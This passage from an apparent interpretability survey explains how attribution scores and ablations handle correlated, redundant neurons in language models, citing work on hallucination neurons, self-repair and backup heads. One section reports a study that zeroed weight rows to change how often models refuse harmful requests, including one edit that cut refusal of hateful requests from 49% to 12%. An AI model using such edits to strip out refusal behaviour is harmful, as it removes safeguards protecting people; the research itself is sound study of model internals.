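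The claim that only the selected neurons can detect false answers has lost most of its support, because a largely different set did as well on NQ-Open and random sets of a few hundred neurons can do as well as selected ones. None of these studies tested whether the selected neurons are the only ones that affect compliance, which could be true even if thousands of others predict false answers. Testing this would require selecting a second set that predicts them equally well and shares no neurons with the first, then scaling both sets in the same way.

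## How attribution scores divide credit among correlated neurons

An attribution score is a number meant to measure how much a neuron contributes to an output or behaviour. One example is a probe weight, which Gao and colleagues used to measure a neuron's role in hallucination. Researchers use many other scores, and they disagree when neurons are correlated. Given a causal neuron and its near-copy, some scores credit only the causal neuron, some credit both almost equally, and some can credit only the copy.

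### Explaining the probe or the network

Most attribution scores describe how a function depends on its inputs. In neuron-level work, that function can be the probe, which predicts the label from activations, or the later layers of the network, which compute the model's output from the same activations. If a sparse probe keeps only A but the network's rule is output = B, an accurate score for the probe will credit A alone, even though the network's output depends only on B. A better method of explaining the probe would not correct this mismatch.

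In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) tried to separate errors in the attribution score from differences in the function each network learned. They generated artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 460 cells and a target that was the sum of 460 functions, one per cell, so they knew each cell's true contribution. They made nine versions of the data with increasingly correlated cells and trained ten networks for each combination of correlation level and dataset size, which ranged from 1,000 to 1 million examples, for a total of 360 networks.

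Stronger correlation made the agreement between the attributions and the true contributions much more variable, but did not lower it on average. With a million examples, the networks matched the target closely and most of the extra variation disappeared. Two tests of whether the attributions matched each network's own behaviour gave similar results at every level of correlation. Krell and colleagues therefore concluded that the networks had learned different functions, not that the scores had become less accurate. The evidence for this is indirect, because both tests change some cells without changing the cells correlated with them, which produces maps unlike the training data.

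In a neuron study the language model is fixed, so this kind of variation affects the probe. A researcher can check for it by refitting the probe on new samples and seeing whether the credit shifts to different neurons. In the geoscience study, networks whose attributions agreed with each other also tended to agree with the truth, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that the attributions are right, because probes fitted to labels with the same systematic error can all favour the same wrong neuron.

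### Association scores

The simplest scores compare a neuron's activations with the labels and need neither a probe nor the network's later layers. One is the mean difference:

*m*ⱼ = average of *x*ⱼ on positive examples − average of *x*ⱼ on negative examples.

Another attribution score is the AUROC of a single neuron, with its activation used as the classifier's output. In the binary version of the two-neuron example, A and B both have a mean difference of 1 and an AUROC of 1, whichever network produced the recordings. In the noisy version, where their correlations with the label are 0.80 and 0.792, the AUROCs are 0.970 and 0.967 if the two classes are equal in size and the activations are normally distributed within each.

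Scores computed separately for each neuron can't distinguish a causal neuron from a correlated proxy, but they don't discard either one. As a result, the ten top-scoring neurons may all carry the same signal.

Fan and colleagues compared the mean difference with five other ways of ranking neurons. Three were probes with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or both (the elastic net). The fourth measured how often strong activations coincided with a concept, and the fifth added neurons one at a time to a classifier that assumes normal distributions. The researchers ranked the 768 coordinates of a layer's output in BERT and two related models for concepts such as parts of speech.

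In BERT, the mean difference shared up to 66% of its top neurons with the elastic net and up to 55% with the L1 probe. The L2 probe never shared more than 29% with another method. Fan and colleagues' summary that methods share more than 60% of their top neurons describes only the best pairs. No method's average overlap with the others exceeded 0.27, compared with 0.02 for a random ranking.

One proposal is that neurons found by several methods are more informative, and that agreement with other methods measures a method's quality. Redundancy makes this measure hard to interpret. Suppose a layer contains ten groups of ten nearly identical neurons, and each group carries a different signal of a slightly different strength. The top ten neurons by mean difference would all come from the strongest group, while an L1 probe would tend to select one neuron from each group. The two lists would share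 one neuron, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05, even though every neuron on both lists carries a real signal.

Fan and colleagues' results for the last layers may show this effect. On a rank-aware measure of agreement, the L1 probe scored 0.35 and the L2 probe 0.51 in the last layer of RoBERTa, whereas the L1 probe was slightly ahead in BERT. Fan and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's last layer contains many highly correlated neurons. They also acknowledge that a correct method could score poorly because it differs from several similar ones.

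### Probe weights and permutation importance

A probe's weights are its most direct attribution scores. Permutation importance instead measures how much the probe relies on a neuron. The researcher shuffles that neuron's values across examples, leaves everything else unchanged, and records how much the average error rises.

For a lasso probe on standardised activations, the rise in squared error is

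2*w*ⱼ² + 2λ|*w*ⱼ|.

The first part comes from replacing the neuron's value with an unrelated one, and the second from the neuron's covariance with the residual, which the penalty fixes at λ. The formula depends on the neuron only through its weight, so permutation importance ranks neurons by absolute weight, and a near-copy with zero weight has zero importance.

Splitting a weight between near-copies also lowers their total importance. When λ is 0.3 and the probe uses only A, A has a weight of 0.50 and an importance of 0.80. If A and B both correlate with the label at 0.80, each gets a weight of 0.25 and an importance of 0.275. Shuffling both together, so that their values stay paired, raises the error by 0.80, but their separate importances add up to 0.55.

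A researcher can also shuffle a neuron's values across inputs as the network runs. In the binary example, suppose A and B are both 1 on half of the inputs and both 0 on the rest. The average squared change in the output is then 0.5 for A and 0 for B in the proxy network, 0.125 for each neuron in the shared network, and 0.25 for each in the backup network. The backup neurons get some credit because shuffling sometimes switches one neuron on while the other is off.

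### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron's activation, ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ, measures how fast the output changes as the activation moves slightly from its current value. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) distinguishes this sensitivity from attribution, the amount a feature contributes to the output. A common way to estimate attribution is to multiply the gradient by the activation.

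In the proxy network, the gradients for A and B are 1 and 0, and in the shared network they are 0.5 each. The backup network outputs min(1, A+B), and when both activations are 1, the sum is 2. Lowering either activation slightly leaves the sum above 1 and the output unchanged, so both gradients are zero. Multiplying each gradient by its activation still gives zero. A researcher who used these scores would conclude that neither neuron matters, although removing both would reduce the output to 0.

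Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the observed activations *x*:

IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) × average of ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ along the line.

Along the line that starts at (0, 0), the backup network's output rises until both neurons reach 0.5 and then stays flat. Each neuron's gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest, so each neuron gets a score of 0.5. In the shared network, each gradient is 0.5 along the whole line, so each neuron again gets 0.5. The proxy network still gives scores of 1 and 0, because a neuron that the function ignores has a gradient of zero everywhere.

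The two results match because the shared and backup outputs both depend only on the sum A + B, so A and B always have equal gradients. Integrated gradients therefore divide the change in output in proportion to how far each neuron has moved from zero. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists this property, called proportionality, among those one might want from a score. Proportionality is a reasonable way to divide a total, but the resulting scores don't show whether the function needs both neurons or only one.

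Changing the baseline can distinguish the two networks. If the line starts at the average activations, (0.5, 0.5), each neuron in the shared network gets 0.25. In the backup network, the output is already 1 at that point, so there is no change to attribute and both neurons get zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes the baseline as determining which question an attribution answers. With a zero baseline, the question is what produced the output at all, while with an average baseline it is why the output differs from the output at typical activations.

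Correlated neurons can also be in different layers. Suppose that A is in an early layer and drives B, which is in a later layer and alone produces the output. Both are causal neurons. Integrated gradients give all the credit to A when computed at A's layer and to B when computed at B's layer, so adding the scores across layers would count the same effect twice.

### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

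Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply them to neurons, a researcher defines *v*(*S*), the expected output when only the values of the neurons in a set *S* are known. The neurons then join the set one at a time, and a neuron's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders:

φⱼ = average of [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)], where *S* contains the neurons that came before *j*.

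Shapley values add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output. Each neuron's value depends on how one fills in the unknown neurons. Conditional Shapley values draw the unknown neurons from their distribution given the known ones, while interventional Shapley values draw them from their usual distribution, whatever the known values are.

Take output = A, with A and B normally distributed around zero, a correlation of 0.99 and both activations at 2.

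| Known neurons | *v*, conditional | *v*, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1.98 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 |

In the conditional version, A adds 2 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes after B, for an average of 1.01. B adds 1.98 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after A, for an average of 0.99. B, the proxy, therefore gets almost half of the credit. In the interventional version, A gets 2 and B gets 0.

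Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the interventional version is right for explaining a function. They were responding to Lundberg and Lee, who defined SHAP values conditionally but whose widely used software calculated an interventional approximation. Janzing and colleagues worried that others would "improve" the software by making it match the definition. They distinguish an object's real features from the numbers a researcher feeds into an algorithm. The features may depend on one another, but the researcher can change one input without changing the rest, and the inputs cause the output. The interventional calculation needs no other causal knowledge.

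Sundararajan and Najmi showed the same problem with real data. They fitted a lasso to ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients. The lasso used only three of the measurements, but conditional Shapley values also credited the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi also found that if one estimates a conditional average from recorded examples with exactly the same value, and no two examples share a value, every feature gets equal credit. This would happen with neurons, because their activations are close to continuous.

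The alternative, the conditional approach, requires modeling how the neurons depend on each other, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists as a disadvantage. Even if all activations were normally distributed, modeling the 348,160 neurons that Cavus and colleagues gave their probe would mean estimating about 61 billion distinct variances and covariances from datasets of at most 20,000 responses.

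Defenders of conditional values object to evaluating a function on input combinations that never occur. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these scores, Aas, Jullum and Løland argue that this can produce implausibly large values for highly correlated features. For example, the function 3A − 2B stays close to A on real inputs, and its output is 2 when both activations are 2. The interventional values are then 6 for A and −4 for B, while the conditional values are 1.05 and 0.95. The interventional values correctly describe the function, but an equally accurate function with different weights would give quite different ones.

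Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. In the first of two experiments illustrating this, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. This lowered the predicted risk far more when the features were ranked by interventional values, because conditional values gave credit to features the model barely used.

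Their second experiment is closer to sparse probing. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, made an artificial label from the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and fitted a lasso. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. The lasso had given some causal genes little or no weight in favour of correlated ones, and the conditional values gave those causal genes some credit. Interventional values also spread credit among correlated genes when the model was an elastic net instead of a lasso.

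For neurons, this suggests using conditional values on the probe to list candidates and interventional values on the network to test them. If the probe is 0.50 × A and both A and B have an activation of 2, the conditional values are 0.505 for A and 0.495 for B. This puts B, a near-copy of A, back on the candidate list despite its zero weight, but we can't tell from these values which of the two the network uses.

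*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes filling in the unknown features according to a causal diagram. The results match the interventional values when a common cause explains the correlation, but can differ when one feature drives another. If A drives B and the output is B, then with the same numbers as before, A gets 0.99 and B gets 1.01. If the output is A instead, B gets nothing because changing B has no effect on A. The method may suit transformers, because while the model processes a fixed text, neurons in earlier layers can drive those in later layers but not the reverse. However, it still requires knowing how strongly each neuron drives the others.

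### Equal credit for shared and backup neurons

The table lists every score for the binary example when both neurons are at 1. For the scores that use a distribution, both neurons are at 1 on half of the inputs and at 0 on the other half.

| Score (A / B) | Proxy network | Shared network | Backup network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Permutation importance | 0.5 / 0 | 0.125 / 0.125 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
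| Gradient | 1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Interventional Shapley | 0.5 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |

Conditional Shapley values are the same for all three networks because they depend only on the outputs for inputs that occur. Interventional Shapley values identify the proxy but are the same for the shared and backup networks. This is because the scores must add up to a fixed total and interchangeable neurons must get equal scores, so two interchangeable neurons each get half.

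The information that separates the networks is present in *v* before the averaging. Let *v* be the output when a researcher sets every neuron outside *S* to zero. In the shared network, A alone gives 0.5 and so does B. In the backup network, either alone gives 1. The interaction between the two neurons,

*v*(A and B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(neither),

is 0 in the shared network and −1 in the backup network.

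In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) calculated Shapley values for units inside networks by disabling different combinations of units and measuring performance. They acknowledge that the individual values cannot reveal redundancy and suggest analysing pairs of units.

One experiment used small networks with 200 hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance when training had included an L1 or L2 penalty, but only to 50% without a penalty. Unlike a sparse probe's penalty, these penalties applied to the network's own weights, so they changed how many neurons the network relied on.

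They also studied Mixtral, a language model in which each of 32 layers has eight alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-valued expert. The 70 experts may contribute little to arithmetic, or they may be redundant with one another.

Shapley values can greatly understate the importance of backup neurons when a behaviour also needs other neurons. Suppose a behaviour requires all of ten neurons, plus at least one of two others, A and B. If the neurons are added one at a time, A gets credit only when it comes after all ten but before B, which happens in 1 order in 132. Its Shapley value is therefore about 0.008, and so is B's, while each of the ten gets about 0.098. Yet removing A and B together stops the behaviour, as does removing any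 one of the ten. A researcher who discards neurons with low values could discard both.

Computation time also limits the method. The Mixtral analysis took almost nine days on one processor, using 1,000 random orders of 256 experts. Using the same number of orders for 348,160 neurons would require about 1,360 times as many measurements.

### Inputs the network never receives

Permutation importance and interventional Shapley values both combine one neuron's value with other neurons' values from different inputs. In the noisy example, the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.14 on real inputs and 1.41 after shuffling, so the two values are typically ten times further apart than in the data. The network was not trained to handle such pairs, so its output on them may be poor evidence of how it normally operates.

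One response is to replace A's value only with values from examples where B is about the same. The pairs then look realistic, but the test loses most of its power. If the output is A, its mean squared change is 2 under ordinary shuffling but only 0.04 under this restricted shuffling, so A looks unimportant even though it is the only neuron that affects the output. For a probe, one can instead remove A and refit, but the refitted probe can then use B in its place. In the proxy example, the squared error of an unpenalised fit would rise only from 0.36 to 0.37.

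The argument by Janzing and colleagues implies a different reply, that the function has a definite output for any input, realistic or not. This is persuasive for the two-neuron example, because only unrealistic inputs can distinguish the three networks. The objection still limits what we can conclude from the reply, since a neuron that could produce a behaviour in an unusual state may not be what produces it normally.

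In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) zeroed rows of a language model's weight matrices, where each row produces one number in an attention or feed-forward layer. As a control, they compared the damage from zeroing the rows that a score ranked lowest with the damage from zeroing an equal number that it ranked highest. Any harm from zeroing itself should affect both cases and cancel out. As a further control, they ranked rows at random, and zeroing the lowest-ranked rows then had no advantage over zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

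This is a good answer to the claim that removal tests measure only shock, but a weaker one to the possibility that removing some rows causes more shock than removing others. Removing a row with large outputs moves the network further from its normal state than removing one with small outputs, so unrealistic states could still explain part of the difference between the two cases.

### Stable rankings and disjoint sets

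Eswar and colleagues used this test to compare seven ways of ranking rows in five language models. They checked how similar each method's rankings were when calculated from 8 and from 128 text samples. Then they removed the 30% of rows each method ranked least important and measured perplexity, which should stay low if the ranking is good. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. LRP, or layer-wise relevance propagation, passes credit for the output backwards through the network one layer at a time.

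| Ranking method | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of output | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Weight size times input size | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66 |

The two most stable rankings were by far the worst. A few samples are enough to estimate how large a row's output usually is, but size doesn't show whether the model needs the row. Even the best result is poor compared with the perplexity of about 6 that Cherilyn and Safaai measured for the intact model. The comparison also matters for the bootstrap test that Cavus and colleagues applied to hallucination neurons, because a set that stayed the same in every resample could still be the wrong one.

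Eswar and colleagues then looked for rows that help a model comply with harmful requests, so that removing them would make it refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the rows chosen by integrated gradients, LRP or the combination raised refusal of hateful and criminal requests to between 82% and 95%. In a separate run, removing LRP's rows led to 81% refusal of hateful requests, compared with an average of 27% for random rows from the same layers. Removing the rows with the largest average outputs lowered refusal of hateful requests from 49% to 12%.

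The edits also made the models refuse many more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and made them worse at maths. The rows may therefore control more than whether the models comply with harmful requests.

Integrated gradients and LRP reached this result through largely different rows. The Jaccard similarity between their top 1% of rows was only 0.03 to 0.06 in every model and type of harm. The paper equates this with 3 to 6 shared rows in every 100, but for two lists of equal length it means about 6 to 11, compared with 1 for random lists. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient, and explicitly do not claim that any set is necessary or unique.

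The top lists from LRP and integrated gradients could overlap more when compared by neuron than by row. Llama's neurons are gated, so zeroing either a neuron's gate row or its input row silences it. Over three quarters of LRP's top rows in Llama-3.1-8B were of these two types. If LRP chose a neuron's gate row and integrated gradients chose its input row, the two choices would count as different even though both edits silence the same neuron. Counting neurons instead of rows would show how often this happened.

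Even if the two sets are different, they don't behave like backup neurons, since removing either set was enough to change the behaviour. A shared network with a threshold fits this result better. For example, if a model complies only when (A+B)/2 is above 0.75, removing either A or B makes it refuse.

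## What interventions show when several neurons carry the signal

A researcher cannot distinguish the three two-neuron networks using recordings, but can with three ablations. Suppose A and B are both 1, so every network outputs 1. The researcher sets A alone to 0, then B alone, then both, and records how far the output falls each time.

| Network | Loss from ablating A | Loss from ablating B | Loss from ablating both | Interaction |
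|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, output = A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared, output = (A+B)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup, output = min(1, A+B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

interaction = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B).

It is 0 when removing one neuron costs the same whether or not the other is still there. In the backup network it is 1, because neither removal has any effect until the other neuron has gone. (The Shapley calculation gave −1 for this network because it counted output produced instead of output lost.)

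### Two explanations for a null result

If a sparse probe selects one of the two neurons and ablating it changes nothing, the probe may have picked the proxy. In the proxy network, this means the researcher ablated B and left A, the cause, intact. B has no effect, but it would be wrong to conclude that the signal it carries plays no part in the behaviour.

The other explanation is that the selected neuron has a backup. Then even the conclusion about the selected neuron is wrong, because that neuron can sustain the whole behaviour by itself.

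To distinguish these explanations, the researcher also has to ablate the unselected neuron alone, because ablating both neurons gives a loss of 1 either way. If ablating the unselected neuron gives a loss of 1, the selected neuron was a proxy. If it gives a loss of 0, either neuron can carry the signal without the other. The weak or null effects of suppressing hallucination neurons on factual accuracy could have either explanation.

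This test requires knowing which unselected neuron to try. Gemma 3 4B has far too many pairs of neurons to ablate one by one, and a backup may consist of more than one neuron.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Ablation studies usually rely on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this idea systematically misses redundant causes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, so by the counterfactual test neither throw caused the break. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it occurs in the backup network when both neurons are at 1.

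In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it if she had not thrown. Mueller treats attention heads that take over after an ablation as a case of preemption. He suggests that ordinary ablation finds the first cause but not the second, which appears only after a researcher removes the first. It finds the first only if the backup is incomplete, because a perfect backup would hide the first cause too.

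Mueller recommends switching components on as well as off. If A and B both start at 0, switching on B alone distinguishes all three networks without a joint intervention, because it produces the only pair of values for which all three outputs differ. However, switching a neuron on shows what it can do, which may differ from what it does in normal operation.

According to Mueller, as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, though there were already examples of preemption. He thought causes of the same effect would often add up, as they do in the shared network, in which case ablating each one alone would reveal it.

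### Self-repair after an ablation

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, the parallel units within its attention layers. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how it completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three "name-mover" heads help produce the answer, Mary. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads compensated for much of the loss. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that later layers compensated for ablated ones in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, which they named the Hydra effect. Such compensation is now generally called self-repair.

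*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the margin for the GPT-2 case, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, before the model converts scores to probabilities. Ablating the three name-movers changed the margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. This is the same positive interaction as in the backup network, but between heads instead of neurons.

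Gong and colleagues also prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same single-unit measurements in the intact model. For example, neuron B has zero gradient and zero ablation effect in both the backup network and the proxy network. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of components, then rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This takes two measurements per candidate, however many interactions link the candidate to the removed set.

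Ranking GPT-2's heads this way separated the eight known backups from the rest with an AUROC of 0.94, while the best score from the intact model alone reached 0.67. Part of this agreement is circular, because earlier researchers had identified the backups by how they changed after much the same ablation. Gong and colleagues obtained better evidence by removing the name-movers and holding the top-ranked heads at their original outputs, so that they could not change in response. The margin then fell sharply, which means the change in those heads was sustaining the answer.

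Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a network can appear to repair itself after an ablation without any unit switching on. Suppose unit A adds 1 to the output, while unit B reads A and subtracts 0.4, leaving 0.6. Ablating A also silences B, so the output falls by 0.6 instead of 1. The 0.4 that looks like repair is the amount B no longer subtracts. They call a unit like B a counterweight.

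The counterweight also produces a positive interaction. Ablating A lowers the output by 0.6, ablating B alone raises it by 0.4, and ablating both lowers it by 0.6, so the interaction is 0.6 − (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4. A positive interaction therefore doesn't prove that B is a backup. Ablating B alone helps distinguish the two cases, because removing a dormant backup leaves the behaviour unchanged, while removing a counterweight strengthens it.

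To test this account, Ahmad and colleagues used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation to their activation on a matched statement with the opposite truth value, and measured the contribution of later units at each step. Of the 81 units, 68 responded approximately in a straight line, 52 against the signal and 16 with it. A unit that switched on only after damage would instead stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between reasonably well (out-of-sample R² between 0.65 and 0.91).

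The balance of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere, since Ahmad and colleagues considered only units whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth, on one task and at one token. Their results for GPT-2 small are harder to reconcile with those of Gong and colleagues. Both groups agree that the heads' contributions change after the ablation. But Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight-line rule and that all seven were counterweights before the ablation, whereas Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until then.

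### Joint effects below the sum

A joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects suggests that the neurons back each other up, but a smaller one can arise when both are needed. A fourth network, output = min(A, B), fits the same recordings as the other three. It produces the behaviour only if both neurons are on, so neither can compensate for the loss of the other. Ablating A, B or both reduces the output by 1, so the interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

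When two neurons form a chain, removing both can also have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. If neuron A drives neuron B and B alone produces the output, removing either one breaks the chain, and removing the other as well adds nothing. A joint effect below the sum therefore shows that the effects of the two removals overlap, but not that one neuron could replace the other.

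The signs of the interactions reverse when a researcher starts with both neurons off and switches them on. In the backup network, either neuron alone produces the full output, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the individual effects. In the min(A, B) network, neither neuron has any effect alone, so the joint effect is larger than that sum. Readers therefore need to know the starting point to interpret an interaction.

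Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, found that ablating several features together in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, almost always had a smaller effect than the sum of their single effects. The study ablated features from sparse autoencoders rather than neurons. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Kendiukhov took eight triplets of features from layers 0, 5 and 11, ablated them singly, in pairs and all together, and measured the effect on features in layer 17. For triplets from the same biological pathway, the ratio of the size of the joint effect to the summed sizes of the single effects averaged 0.59. The corresponding ratio for pairs in an earlier study was 0.74. Of 5,000 measured effects,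 94.1% were below the sum and 0.14% were above it.

Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy that deepens as more features are involved, and takes the lack of effects above the sum to mean that the model has no logical gates requiring several features at once. The second inference is backwards, because such a gate is the min(A, B) network, in which ablations have joint effects *below* the sum. Effects above the sum are the pattern of the backup network, which these triplets hardly ever show. Because each triplet spans three layers, some of the features may also form chains.

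The case is weaker still because the ratio uses only the sizes of the effects and ignores their signs. If one feature raises a layer-17 feature and another lowers it by the same amount, their joint effect and the ratio are both zero, even though their effects add exactly. Effects that add exactly can therefore never give a ratio above 1 and often give one below it. The fall from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triplets also does not require redundancy to deepen. If three features have equal effects and overlap only in pairs, a pair ratio of 0.74 implies a triplet ratio of 0.48, which is lower than the 0.59 Kendiukhov observed. The experiment provides evidence that the ablations overlap in what they damage, but not that the features are substitutes.

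### Joint effects above the sum, and the scale of measurement

Oskin found the opposite in the small language model with the unusual feed-forward design, where the function-word direction mattered far more than the single unit. Removing the direction of a unit that responds to sentence boundaries raised the loss 228 times as much as removing a random direction.

Whole blocks of these units behaved similarly. Oskin removed the block from one layer at a time, and the increases in loss added up to about 3.5 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Removing the first layer's block raised the loss by 2.23 nats, while removing any later block alone raised it only slightly. Removing all the blocks together raised the loss by 5.16 nats, about 1.7 more than the sum of the separate increases.

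Backup between layers is one possible explanation for the excess. Removing an equal number of ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, but Oskin gives no layer-by-layer figures for those units, so the excess may not be specific to these blocks. The loss function can also produce an excess that is absent from the model's scores. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with a margin of 3, and two neurons each contribute 2 to that margin. Their effects on the margin add exactly.

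| Measure | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in margin | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Rise in loss (nats) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Change of answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This shared network gives the same row as the backup network when the outcome is the model's choice of answer, but when the outcome is the loss, the joint effect is 2.4 times the sum of the individual effects. Accuracy, refusal rates and other yes-or-no outcomes are therefore poor measures of interaction, because any behaviour with some margin will persist after small removals and fail after larger ones.

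The six Llama neurons that act after the article *an* may not be a case of overdetermination, even though only ablating them together had a large effect. The researchers measured the effect as KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in the scores. Six equal contributions that simply added up would therefore have about 36 times the effect of one.

### How far an ablation moves a neuron

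The replacement value also affects the result. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 2 on a matched false one. Patching in the value from the false statement changes the activation by 1, while setting it to zero changes it by 3, and most of that larger change is unrelated to the difference between true and false.

Ahmad and colleagues express this as a dose,

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ,

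where *v* is the replacement value, *m* is the average of the two activations and Δ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the original one. The dose is 1 when the neuron keeps its normal value, 0 when it is midway between the two statements and −1 when it takes the opposite statement's value. For the neuron above, *m* is 2.5 and Δ is −1, so setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −5. The dose also varies between pairs of statements. If the activations were 3 and 2.8, zero would be a dose of −29. A researcher who zeroes the same neuron on every input is therefore running a different experiment on each one.

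According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), the effect of patching one component includes interaction terms that depend on the state of other components. The paper proves that these terms grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations, and are negligible if the model responds almost linearly between the two. In the GPT-2 name task, the interactions caused patching to miss some components and overstate the importance of others.

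### Every subset of twelve neurons

In a small enough group of neurons, a researcher can measure every interaction. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this in response to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from Scar to Simba. Removing 18 random neurons did not have this effect. Yavuz asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary and whether different neurons could have the same effect. Yavuz intervened on all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons at the last token of the prompt.

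In the simpler task, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions, each with two options for a country's capital. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The 12 neurons' individual effects added up almost perfectly (R² of 0.99, with a slope of 1.00), and the group had nearly the same effect on ten new questions. These results suggest that a well-defined set of neurons supplies the answer.

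But replacing the neurons' activations with their values on other capital questions changed the margin by 1% or less. The neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, typically about 2.5 in size and differing by only 0.12 between questions. If their effect is roughly linear, a change of 0.12 should alter the margin by only about 1%, which fits the result. The neurons do have a causal effect, since the model relies on their steady output to answer confidently, but there is no sign that they help it pick Paris over Stockholm.

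The second task used chains of two facts. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each chain, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a question that asks only for the first step, Simba. A subset of these neurons "flips" the answer if, after patching, the model scores the first token of "Simba" above the first token of "Scar".

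| Model | Chains tested | Flipped by all 12 | Smallest subset that flips: median (range) | Flipped chains with disjoint subsets that flip | Median effect of all 12, relative to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 4 (1 to 6) | 3 of 10 | 1.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 2 (1 to 8) | 7 of 10 | 1.89 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 2 (1 to 7) | 7 of 8 | 1.82 |

Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. With all 12 selected neurons patched, the models began their written answers with the intermediate fact in 9, 9 and 8 chains respectively. A few neurons were usually enough to flip an answer, and in 17 of the 28 flipped chains, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it.

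These subsets, like the disjoint sets of rows that Eswar and colleagues found, are more consistent with a shared network that has a threshold than with a pair of backups. They are also evidence against unique localization.

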